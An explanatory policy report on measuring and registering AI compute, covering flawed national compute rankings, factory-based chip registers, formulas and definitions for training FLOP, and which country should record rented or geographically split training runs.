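A ranking by the data-graphics site Voronoi (2025) gives the United States about 39.6 million H100-equivalents and the top ten countries 79 million. Epoch estimates that the whole world had about 20 million at the end of 2025, and the customs data imply that fewer than 15 million of them were in the US.

For some countries, the ranking's compute totals don't fit its chip counts. The UK's 120,000 H100-equivalents come from 52,000 chips, or about 2.3 per chip, and France's figure is 2.4. Both are believable for recent chips. The figure for the United States is 7. The United Arab Emirates is listed with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from 188,000 chips, or over 120 per chip, and South Korea with about 250 per chip, though no chip on sale was nearly that fast.

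The most likely explanation is that the compute figures include planned data centres, while the chip counts leave out projects whose developers have announced only a capacity. This is a guess, because Voronoi gives no source or definition. One possible source is the dataset of large AI clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which researchers at Epoch AI and two other institutions compiled. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's cluster data to chart planned expansion to 2030, and included planned clusters with no stated year in the 2030 total. Adding up such a list without separating existing clusters from announced ones would give very large totals for the US and the Gulf states.

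The same source would explain the low figure for China, 400,000 H100-equivalents. The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese entries as a lower bound because they include only verified systems and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce. Epoch's ownership share implies about 1 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counts smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, estimates 2.8 million using two separate methods, though this estimate is meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. The US has about 100 times as much compute as China in the ranking, but only about seven times as much in Epoch's customs estimates.

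Voronoi also wrongly equates 79 million H100-equivalents with 79 exaflops, or 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Even at 16-bit precision, an H100 performs close to 10^15 FLOP/s, so the correct figure is about 1,000 times higher. These errors could change how a government sees its own position. The UK's 120,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.15% of the ranking's total but 0.6% of Epoch's world total.

### Registering each chip at the factory

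A register based on serial numbers would record individual chips instead of estimating totals from prices and market shares. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how to build a "chip owner directory", starting at the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the manufacturing standard that efficient training chips require. Monitors would count output at each plant, for example with continuous video of key machines, and watch sales of chipmaking equipment to detect new plants.

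Chip factories produce silicon wafers, each with many chips on it, and other companies cut up the wafers and package the chips. There are more packaging companies than chip factories, so each would have to record what it received and passed on. If wafers or chips went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. When a finished chip reached its owner, the directory would link the chip's permanent identification number to that owner. Owners would report resales and damage, and inspectors would check randomly chosen chips against the directory.

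The resulting accounts should balance. If factories have made 1 million chips and owners have reported 960,000 in their possession and 15,000 destroyed, 25,000 are missing, and the directory shows who last had them. A sales estimate can't show how many are missing, because the manufacturer earns the same revenue from a smuggled chip as from one in a registered data centre.

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar international register, with reports from producers, sellers and resellers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes tracking each chip from the factory to its destruction, beginning with a register based on reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Belfield also co-wrote the first paper,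 and both draw on Shavit, so they represent one line of thought. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would also record each chip's location and declared purpose.

Reports from the six companies in Belfield's minimum could produce a good total for chip production but only a partial list of owners. In the last quarter of 2025, chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon supplied 92% of the compute shipped by the five largest makers, and TSMC could report AMD's chips. Huawei's chips, about 3%, would probably be missing. Four of the six companies are large owners, but the list leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and the Chinese companies. When Nvidia sells to a server assembler, the records would not show the final owner unless the assembler reported too. Belfield's later stage, with records from every supplier and random audits, would fill in the missing owners.

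Belfield and colleagues estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips, the ones that most need tracking, were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Shavit would exempt individual buyers as long as their share stayed small, and Sastry and colleagues suggest restricting the rules to certain chips or quantities to protect people's privacy. A register that started at the factory would at first miss the chips already sold, but if the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, those chips would make up about 38% of it after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three, even if nobody scrapped any. Owners could also declare their older chips when the register opened.

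The US now has a small part of such a system. Its export-control agency issued a rule on 16 November 2026 that requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. From these reports, the agency should be able to count the chips American companies send to their data centres in those five countries, but not track what happens to the chips after delivery.

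Counting the advanced chips the world produces requires cooperation from the few countries that make them. Shavit concludes that no single government could monitor the supply chain and proposes a consortium. Locating the chips requires reports from every country that receives them. If a registered owner in France sold 10,000 chips to a buyer in a country without a register, France would delete the entries and no other government would add them, so the chips would still be in the world total but no longer in any national one.

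## Measuring the compute used by one training run

Developers filling in a run register have to calculate the FLOP used in each training run, either from the chips and how long they ran or from the size of the model and the amount of training text. With good records, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. Larger differences come from disagreement about which of a project's computations count as part of the run.

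### Calculating from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × utilisation

A chip's peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed that chips reach in practice, typically 20% to 60%. They lose the rest while waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish.

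The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. Because the total chip-hours are known, the number of chips and the length of the run aren't needed. Assuming 50% utilisation of each chip's 989 trillion FLOP/s, the Commission gets about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This estimate would fall outside the EU's 30% margin of error if the true utilisation was below about 35%.

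Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and modern training runs usually last two to four months. From this alone, an outsider could estimate that the run used between 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP (60 days at 20% utilisation) and 10^26 FLOP (120 days at 60%), a sixfold range. A developer with records of the running time and utilisation can calculate a single figure, such as 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP for 70 days at 40%.

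### Calculating from the model

The other method needs no information about chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

During training, the model first makes predictions about a piece of text in the forward pass. For each token, it multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the model from the errors in those predictions. It uses about two operations per parameter to pass the error signal back and another two to work out how each parameter should change. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token.

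If a developer freezes some parameters so that they no longer change, each frozen one needs only four operations per token instead of six, because the computer skips the last step. For example, if a developer adds 20 billion new parameters to a frozen model with 80 billion, perhaps to teach it to handle images, each token takes 440 billion operations instead of 600 billion.

For Llama 3.1 405B, six times 405 billion parameters is 2.43 trillion operations per token. Erben and colleagues use this formula to get a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies that Meta trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The hardware example above gave a similar total because 70 days and 40% are plausible figures for such a run, though they don't come from Meta's records.

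The formula leaves out some of the computation. Language models compare each token with the others in the same text, which takes more arithmetic as texts get longer. Most of Llama's training examples were about 8,000 tokens long, but about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. A more detailed calculation that includes this and other complications gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more than the formula gives. Erben and colleagues recommend the simple formula in most cases, but a more detailed one if developers start training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

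The Commission's test for whether a model is large enough for the simple formula looks ineffective. It requires the number of parameters to be much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the text the model reads. For a text of 131,000 tokens, a twelfth is about 11,000, and every modern language model has millions or billions of parameters, so a model would pass however long its training texts were.

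The number of tokens matters as much as the number of parameters. Among the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22. A token counts each time the model trains on it. Another developer trained a model on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as 10 trillion tokens.

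### Where the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier work cited in the paper found differences of at most a factor of two, but given this standard deviation, the results for a few of the 23 models probably differed by more.

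They want developers to report both figures and regulators to use an average. The main text of their study recommends the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together), but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the figures differ. If the two estimates were 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be just over 10^25 and the harmonic mean just under it, so the developer would have to notify regulators of the model only if they used the geometric mean.

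The two figures are a useful check on each other only if they are independent, and often they aren't. Developers commonly measure utilisation by multiplying the tokens their cluster processes per second by the operations each token needs, then dividing by the cluster's peak speed. If they multiply that utilisation by the peak speed and the running time, the peak speed cancels out and the result is six times parameters times tokens, the same as the other formula. An independent check needs a measure of utilisation from the chips' activity logs.

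Number formats cause errors only in the hardware method. A developer who trained on H100s at 8 bits but used their 16-bit speed in the formula would report half the true figure. The number of operations the model needs doesn't change, so the model method gives the same answer. Many runs mix formats, and for these Erben and colleagues suggest using the speed for the smallest format, though the result may be too high. Both they and the Commission count every operation equally whatever its format, partly because models trained with the same number of FLOP in different formats perform almost equally well.

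The model method is easy to misapply to sparse models. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, only a few of the many sub-networks process each token. Suppose such a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for each token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only active parameters gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, but counting all of them gives 9 × 10^25. The Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters because it is meant for dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token. A developer who applied it to this sparse model would report ten times too much compute.

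Some experimental models replace multiplication with much simpler one-bit operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for these models, based on a comparison of the energy the operations use. A run of 10^26 FLOP by the standard formula would then count as 2.7 × 10^24. This adjustment is hard to reconcile with counting all operations equally, and a developer could use it to bring a very large run below the threshold.

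The Commission accepts either method. Its guidelines say that a provider's notification of a model above the threshold should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider calculated the estimate. The guidelines are not binding, but if providers follow them, the EU's record will contain an amount for each notified model. Providers must make the estimate before the main phase of training begins, so the first amount on record is often a forecast, and a world total should use the final figure.

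### What belongs in the count

Before using either formula, a developer has to decide which computations to include. Besides the main phase of training, a modern project may involve failed experiments, other models that generate training text, and a long period of refinement.

Erben and colleagues count a computation toward a training run if it directly changes the parameters of the final model or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and learning from that move took about 10^11, so counting only the learning would miss 99.8% of the compute. The search counts because the moves it produced reflected the program's own level of play at the time and would have been of little use for training a different program.

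The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions. Its guidelines define training compute in two ways. For ordinary general-purpose models, they count only compute that directly changes the parameters. They use a broader definition, cumulative compute, to decide whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives by far the broadest definition. Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to ban training above 10^27 FLOP. He counts every computation that could have changed the model's output if its result had been different. If some of the input came from another model, the count also includes that model's training and whatever went into it. The count stops only where a person has significantly changed the input.

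Companies have also written rules for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, published an *Issue Brief* that treats training compute as a useful stand-in for capability until better measures are ready. Erben and colleagues built their guidance on the Forum's and say they generally agree with it on technical measurement, so their column in the table is probably close to the industry's position.

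| Computation | European Commission, cumulative compute | Erben and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data (training text written by a model) | Counts generating it, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | Excluded if other developers could reuse the data | Counts generating it and training the model that wrote it |
| Abandoned runs | Excluded if people only learned lessons from them | Excluded | Excluded if a person decided to discard them |
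| Teacher models, which a new model learns to imitate | Excludes training the teacher | Excludes training the teacher, counts running it | Counts both |
| Reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for good answers) | Counts it, but not training the separate model that gives the rewards | Counts it, including the model's own attempts | Counts it and everything it depends on |
| Fine-tuning | Counts it | Counts it, but small items may not need detailed records | Counts it, the original model and preparing the data |
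| Merged models | Counts training all the combined parameters | Counts a shared base once, plus each model's additional training | Implies counting all the models |

All three leave out abandoned runs, but the Commission and Aguirre do so only if people learned from the runs or chose among them. If an automated system ran a thousand trials and kept the best one, both definitions would arguably include the other 999. The two definitions will exclude a smaller share of abandoned runs if developers hand more of their experiments to AI systems.

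Counting rules can give very different totals for merged models. Suppose a developer trains ten separate models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission would count 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues treat this case differently from ordinary merging and would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because joining models tends to combine abilities the models already have. They concede that a developer could use their rule to hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

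Some of the items in the table add little to the total compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one type of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the compute used in the main phase. They also examine a version of the same model that the research institute AllenAI trained further on pairs of better and worse answers. This took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP but raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

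To avoid paperwork over small amounts of compute, one proposal is that developers need not track techniques in detail if these add up to less than 20% of the total. Its wording suggests that developers would also leave these techniques out of the figure they compare with the threshold, unless the regulator asked for them. A model that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 18% of it in untracked techniques, would then appear to be just under 10^25.

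### One project under three definitions

Elm, an invented developer, owns a large model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and uses it as a teacher for a new, cheaper model. The teacher writes private training text for the new model and scores possible next words so that the new model can learn to match its scores. Elm then refines the new model with reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. It also abandoned an earlier attempt after its engineers decided that the design was poor. The figures below are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

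| Item | Compute used | Erben and colleagues | Commission | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training phase of the new model | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Running the teacher to score words | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Running the teacher to write private training text | 2.5 | – | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Training the model that gives rewards | 0.1 | – | – | 0.1 |
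| Training the teacher | 9.0 | – | – | 9.0 |
| Abandoned attempt | 3.0 | – | – | – |
| Total | 23.1 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 20.1 |

If two countries both set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Elm would have to report its model in a country that used the Commission's definition but not in one that used the experts' definition, even though both regulators had applied their rules correctly. Under current laws, the model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by any of the three definitions. Under California's law, which doesn't mention synthetic data, its total would probably be below 10^26 FLOP.

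Publishing the synthetic text would also reduce Elm's total from 1.1 × 10^26 to 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, below the second country's threshold, without changing the model. The Commission leaves out the compute used to generate public data because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text.

The Commission's margin of error could have the same effect. If the true figure is 1.1 × 10^26, an estimate of 8.5 × 10^25 is within the permitted 30%. For models close to a threshold, careful measurement matters about as much as the definition. But the permitted error can't explain why Aguirre's total is 2.4 times the experts'.

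### When another company alters the model

Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the original training compute becomes the provider of the new version. The Commission reserves this status for companies whose changes significantly affect what the model can do or the risk it poses.

The threshold is a proportion because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a trillion extra tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 10 billion parameters and 40 times as much for one with 400 billion. A fixed threshold would cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

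Suppose another company, Fir, uses 10^25 FLOP to adapt Elm's model, which took 1.1 × 10^26 by the Commission's count. Fir does not become a provider, because it used less than a third of that amount, or 3.7 × 10^25. But if Elm keeps its figure secret and Fir cannot estimate it, the default threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 applies and Fir becomes a provider. Fir therefore has a good reason to press Elm for the number. For models below the systemic-risk level, the default is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the amount above which the Commission generally regards a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose. The consultation draft had set that amount at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions.

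As a provider, Fir would have to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. Since Elm's model counts as a systemic risk, the EU would presume that Fir's version does too, and Fir would have to notify the Commission and assess the risks. If Elm had done the work itself, there would be no new model, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the main training phase as part of the same model. Elm's total would rise to 1.2 × 10^26.

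It isn't always clear who changed the model. If Fir refines it through Elm's online service, Elm still holds the parameters. The Commission says that control of the parameters may be an important factor, but that it will look at each case separately.

The rule has two weaknesses. It appears to consider one alteration at a time, so three companies could each add 30% of the original compute in turn, nearly doubling the total, without any of them becoming a provider. It also depends on large changes needing a lot of compute, but altering the small model that improved so much at school mathematics took only about 2% of its original compute. The Commission accepts that few alterations meet the criterion now and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

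The entry for an altered model could show either of two numbers. Under the guidelines, a company should report the compute that triggered its duty to notify, which for Fir would be only the compute for the alteration. But cumulative compute also includes the compute used to train any existing parameters that a developer builds on. If Fir had used 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the alteration, its entry could show either 4 × 10^25 or 1.5 × 10^26. The difference matters little to a regulator deciding whether to examine Fir's model, but it matters a lot to anyone adding up entries for models that share a base.

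### The case for a broad count and the case for a narrow one

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, the main training phase accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data, teacher models and reinforcement learning, which can use a lot of compute but are often left out of current rules. A count that covers only the main phase would miss a growing part of the compute that makes models capable. In Elm's project, for example, much of the new model's ability may come from a teacher that two of the three definitions leave out. Such a count would also give developers a reason to move compute out of the main phase.

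If a threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, a broad count is safer. Overcounting creates some paperwork for the developer and an unnecessary examination for the regulator, but undercounting may mean that nobody examines a capable model.

The case for a narrow count is mostly practical, because a developer often cannot know how much compute went into the data it uses. UltraFeedback, a public collection of model answers for use in training, came from 17 models, many of them from companies that haven't disclosed their training compute. The compute used to produce each example also depends on how many answers were rejected. If the data's producer keeps one answer in ten, each example takes ten times as much compute as generating one answer, and a developer that buys the data may never learn what share was kept.

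If Elm writes its own synthetic data and a rival buys equivalent data from a supplier, Erben and colleagues argue that the two companies should, in fairness, be treated the same. The Commission's rule does this on paper for private data, because it applies regardless of who generated them, but in practice only Elm has the compute figures. A narrow count avoids the problem by leaving out this compute for both companies.

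A higher total also doesn't always mean a more capable model. Merging two models adds up their compute but not their abilities, and a rule that counted both in full might discourage merging, which is a useful technique. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding selected techniques, such as safety training, from the count because safety training can also improve a model's general abilities.

The choice of definition affects which formula a developer can use. The hardware method measures everything that ran on a cluster, which suits a broad count, but it can't easily separate the techniques a narrow count leaves out or include work done on somebody else's chips. The model method can assign each operation to a technique, but to check it, regulators need to know the model's design and the size of its training data, which developers often regard as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues mainly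 recommend the hardware method, so they advise lawmakers not to exclude particular techniques.

The best definition depends on what the figure is for. For a filter, the Commission's count seems a reasonable compromise, since it includes the compute used to generate private data but doesn't require a developer to know the history of every model that contributed. The weakest part of the count is its exemption for public data.

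Aguirre's count suits a ban better. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a developer could train a teacher with 9 × 10^26 FLOP and then use another 9 × 10^26 to train a successor that learned from it. The Commission's count would allow both models as long as running the teacher took less than 10^26 FLOP, whereas Aguirre's would put the successor at 1.8 × 10^27 or more, which is over the limit. But his totals can only grow from one generation to the next. If each generation takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP and learns from the one before, the sixth reaches 1.2 × 10^27, although each run used only a fifth of the limit. Developers would then have to stop using older models as teachers, or governments would have to raise the limit regularly.

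A world total of training compute must count each operation only once. Aguirre's method would count the training of Elm's teacher twice, once in the teacher's entry and again in the new model's. The Commission's and the experts' methods come closer, but both still count a base model's training more than once in some cases.

No single definition suits all these purposes, but a register could serve them all by recording the items separately, as in the table of Elm's project. A regulator could then calculate the total by its own definition, and anyone compiling a world total could leave out compute already counted in another entry. But a breakdown reveals much more than a single total about how a developer trains its models, so developers would probably agree to it only if the register was confidential. They would also need to keep detailed records from the start of a project, because chip-hours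 are difficult to divide up afterwards.

### Who might write a common standard

In 2025, Erben and colleagues found no standard method for measuring training compute across different kinds of model. The Frontier Model Forum writes guidance for companies, the Commission writes it for providers on the European market, and the American states have put their definitions into statutes. Aguirre wants groups of companies to develop common definitions with government agencies and non-governmental organisations.

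The Commission's guidelines are probably the best starting point, because developers worldwide that sell their largest models in Europe already have to make the calculation. But only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the AI Act, and the Commission expects to revise the guidelines, including the list of what developers may leave out, as technology changes. Developers also need some stability, since a new definition halfway through a project could put a model over a threshold that its developer had planned to stay below. A standard would therefore need to date each version of the definition, and each register entry would need to name the version it used.

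## Which country records rented or split compute

Even if every government measured training compute the same way, they would still have to agree on which country's register lists each run. This is obvious when a company trains a model in its own country on its own chips. But many developers rent chips, sometimes abroad, and some now split one run among several sites, so several governments may have a reasonable claim to record it.

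### Four rules for assigning a run

An attribution rule settles which country's register an entry belongs in. Four rules are plausible.

| Rule | Country that records the run | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the chips are | Its officials can visit the site | One site may host only part of a run |
| Owner | Where the company that owns the chips is based | A few companies own most of the chips | Owners may not know what their customers are training |
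| Developer | Where the company that trains the model is based | The developer knows the compute of the whole run | The head office and the parent company may be in different countries |
| Market | Wherever customers can use the model | Governments can ban unregistered models | Popular models appear in many registers and unreleased ones in none |

When a developer rents chips, their owner is usually the compute provider, so the owner rule places rented compute in the provider's home country.

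The EU's AI Act follows the market rule. Epoch AI uses the location rule for its data on buildings and the owner rule for its data on companies. Malaysia may be moving towards a location rule. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

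Each rule needs further definitions. Google DeepMind, for example, has its head office in London and its parent company in California. A developer rule would put its runs in a British register if it went by head office and in an American register if it went by parent company.

Some models also have developers in several countries. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, by the writer Dror Poleg, charts training compute by country using Epoch AI's database of notable models. It divides a jointly developed model's compute equally among the developers' countries so that the compute counts only once. This works for a world total but can hide a run that exceeds a threshold. If an American and a British laboratory jointly used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model, each country would record only 6 × 10^25, which is below a threshold of 10^26.

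### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The owner and developer rules can give very different results. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, which together made up about 15% of the world's chips. Both companies rent nearly all of this hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a register of owners would list almost none of it under their names.

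A company can also own more compute than its own AI laboratory uses. Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, but its laboratory, Google DeepMind, used only about 1.6 million of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that Google rents much of the rest to other firms or uses it for other purposes. SpaceX now rents some of its chips to Anthropic and Google, so Google, itself a large owner, both rents chips to other firms and rents chips from them.

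Compute is harder to count by user than by owner. Epoch's 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 million to 2.5 million, mainly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips. Even an exact figure would not measure training, because companies also use compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did with about half of its compute in 2025.

The choice of rule hardly changes the national totals for these companies, because the renters and their main compute providers are all American. It matters much more when a company rents compute abroad.

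### Renting across a border

In the early 2020s the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top importers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to rental, since Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could apparently pay to use them in another country.

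In one such case, the Shanghai company INF Tech rented servers in Indonesia with about 2,300 Nvidia chips, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation cited in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The deal was worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. The chips are Blackwell models, so they count as about 5,800 H100-equivalents. At 40% of their rated speed, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks. Indonesia would record that run under the location and owner rules, while China would record it under the developer rule.

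American law was also unclear on this point. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't say whether renting the chips to that entity counted. BIS now maintains that renting did count. A register needs to settle in advance whether a tenant is an "end user", because two countries that both attribute chips by end user could still disagree about this.

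### What a compute provider can see

Compute providers are an obvious source of figures for rented compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares them to banks and airlines, which already check their customers' identities and keep records for governments. Providers know whom they bill and have basic technical data on how the hardware runs. From this they can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute the work took. But without access to the customer's code and data, they can't tell what data the customer trained on or which tests it ran on the model.

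Erben and colleagues describe a simple way for a cloud provider to estimate a customer's training compute. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network for long enough has probably carried out a large training run, and the provider can then apply the hardware formula. For 20,000 H100s rented for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the result is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is an upper limit for any single run, because the customer may have used part of the time for experiments or other models.

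A provider's records also cover only its own chips, so no provider can calculate the total if a developer trains partly on its own hardware or rents from two providers. When a developer is its own provider, as Google is, the provider's figure isn't independent of the developer's.

Which government can demand the records depends on where the provider's data centres are. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or rely on partners such as the US. Both are difficult, so Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their providers for usage data and submit it as proof of their own figures. This could work for developers that want to comply, but a government that wants a complete register by location would still depend on the governments of the countries where the chips are.

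Heim, Fist and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the US. Unless many countries impose similar duties on providers, developers can move their work to a country with weaker ones.

### American attempts to make providers report

In January 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft regulation, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), to carry out the 2023 executive order's demands on cloud companies. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their ultimate owners. They would also have had to report any case they knew of in which a foreigner trained a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", as National Law Review quotes the proposal.

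The regulation would have created part of a run register based on the owner rule, so a training run by a French company in an American provider's Irish data centre would have appeared in American records.

The draft US rule on reporting large foreign training runs seems never to have taken effect. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) traces it to two executive orders, one from 2021 on malicious cyber activity and one from 2023 on AI. The duty to report training runs came from the 2023 order, which Trump has since revoked. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reports that two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 to let cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department. They would have had little reason to propose this if providers already had to report large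 foreign runs.

A BIS rule of November 2026, which also introduced the licences for five countries, instead limits what data centres anywhere may do with advanced chips under US export control. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo access to more compute than about 750 H100s provide. That many H100s could perform a little under 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% of rated speed. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia provide nearly eight times that much compute.

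The rule has two features that are useful for register design. It follows the customer's nationality, judged by its headquarters or ultimate parent, even if the customer rents through an intermediary. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also adds up compute across what BIS calls "linked data centers", separate sites that share workloads "as a unified whole". A customer with 400 H100s in each of two linked sites is therefore over the limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that, to apply the rule, operators may need to know who their customers' customers are and how they use the chips.

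The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The licence applications that BIS will receive cover how many chips a customer can use, not its training runs or the FLOP spent on them. They include only customers from countries under an embargo. The rule may also be open to challenge. For years BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule without it.

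### Why developers divide a run between sites

Rented compute can all be in one place. A split training run is harder to attribute to a country because it uses chips at several sites to train a single model.

The main reason to split a run is electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports a forecast that the largest runs of 2030 will need data centres drawing five gigawatts, about as much as New York City. Few places can supply that much to one customer. Suitable land is scarce too, and several smaller data centres are easier to build than a single enormous one.

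In October 2025 Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlined a ten-gigawatt training run split among about a dozen sites over thousands of kilometres. Such a network could fit within the United States but would probably cross several borders in Europe. Epoch expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts before splitting runs this way, so the practice may remain a supplement to giant data centres for some years.

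### How the sites stay in step

Chips that train a model together must keep its parameters in sync, so in an ordinary run they exchange updates after every batch of text, several times a second. The exchange takes longer over long distances because the links carry less data and signals in optical fibre travel at two thirds of the speed of light.

Companies that split a training run across sites can lay more fibre between them. Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies, according to an analyst quoted by Transformer. The sites can also exchange updates less often, with each site training its own copy of the model for a while before they combine what the copies have learned. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports an experiment in which the copies trained separately for up to 500 steps at a time with only a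 small loss of quality.

The loss grows with the number of copies. Going from one to eight is equivalent to reducing the training compute by a factor of 1.5, so a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP across eight such sites would produce a model about as good as one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP at a single site. The register should still record 1.2 × 10^26, because the chips performed that many operations, but it would help to note that the run was split.

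### How far splitting has gone

Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centres. According to Transformer, it isn't clear how many sites it used or how far apart they were, so outsiders can't tell whether the run crossed a border. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* cites such runs as evidence that splitting training across sites could let developers use more power than any one site can supply. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an older forecast, estimated that by 2030 one campus could support a run of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, and a network of campuses could support one of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

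Other developers train models over the ordinary internet, using computers that many people and companies contribute. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this decentralised training. They distinguish it from distributed training, which runs across an organisation's own clusters, and complain that policy debates often confuse the two. One company can report everything about a distributed run, but a decentralised run may have hundreds of contributors in many countries who each know only their own part.

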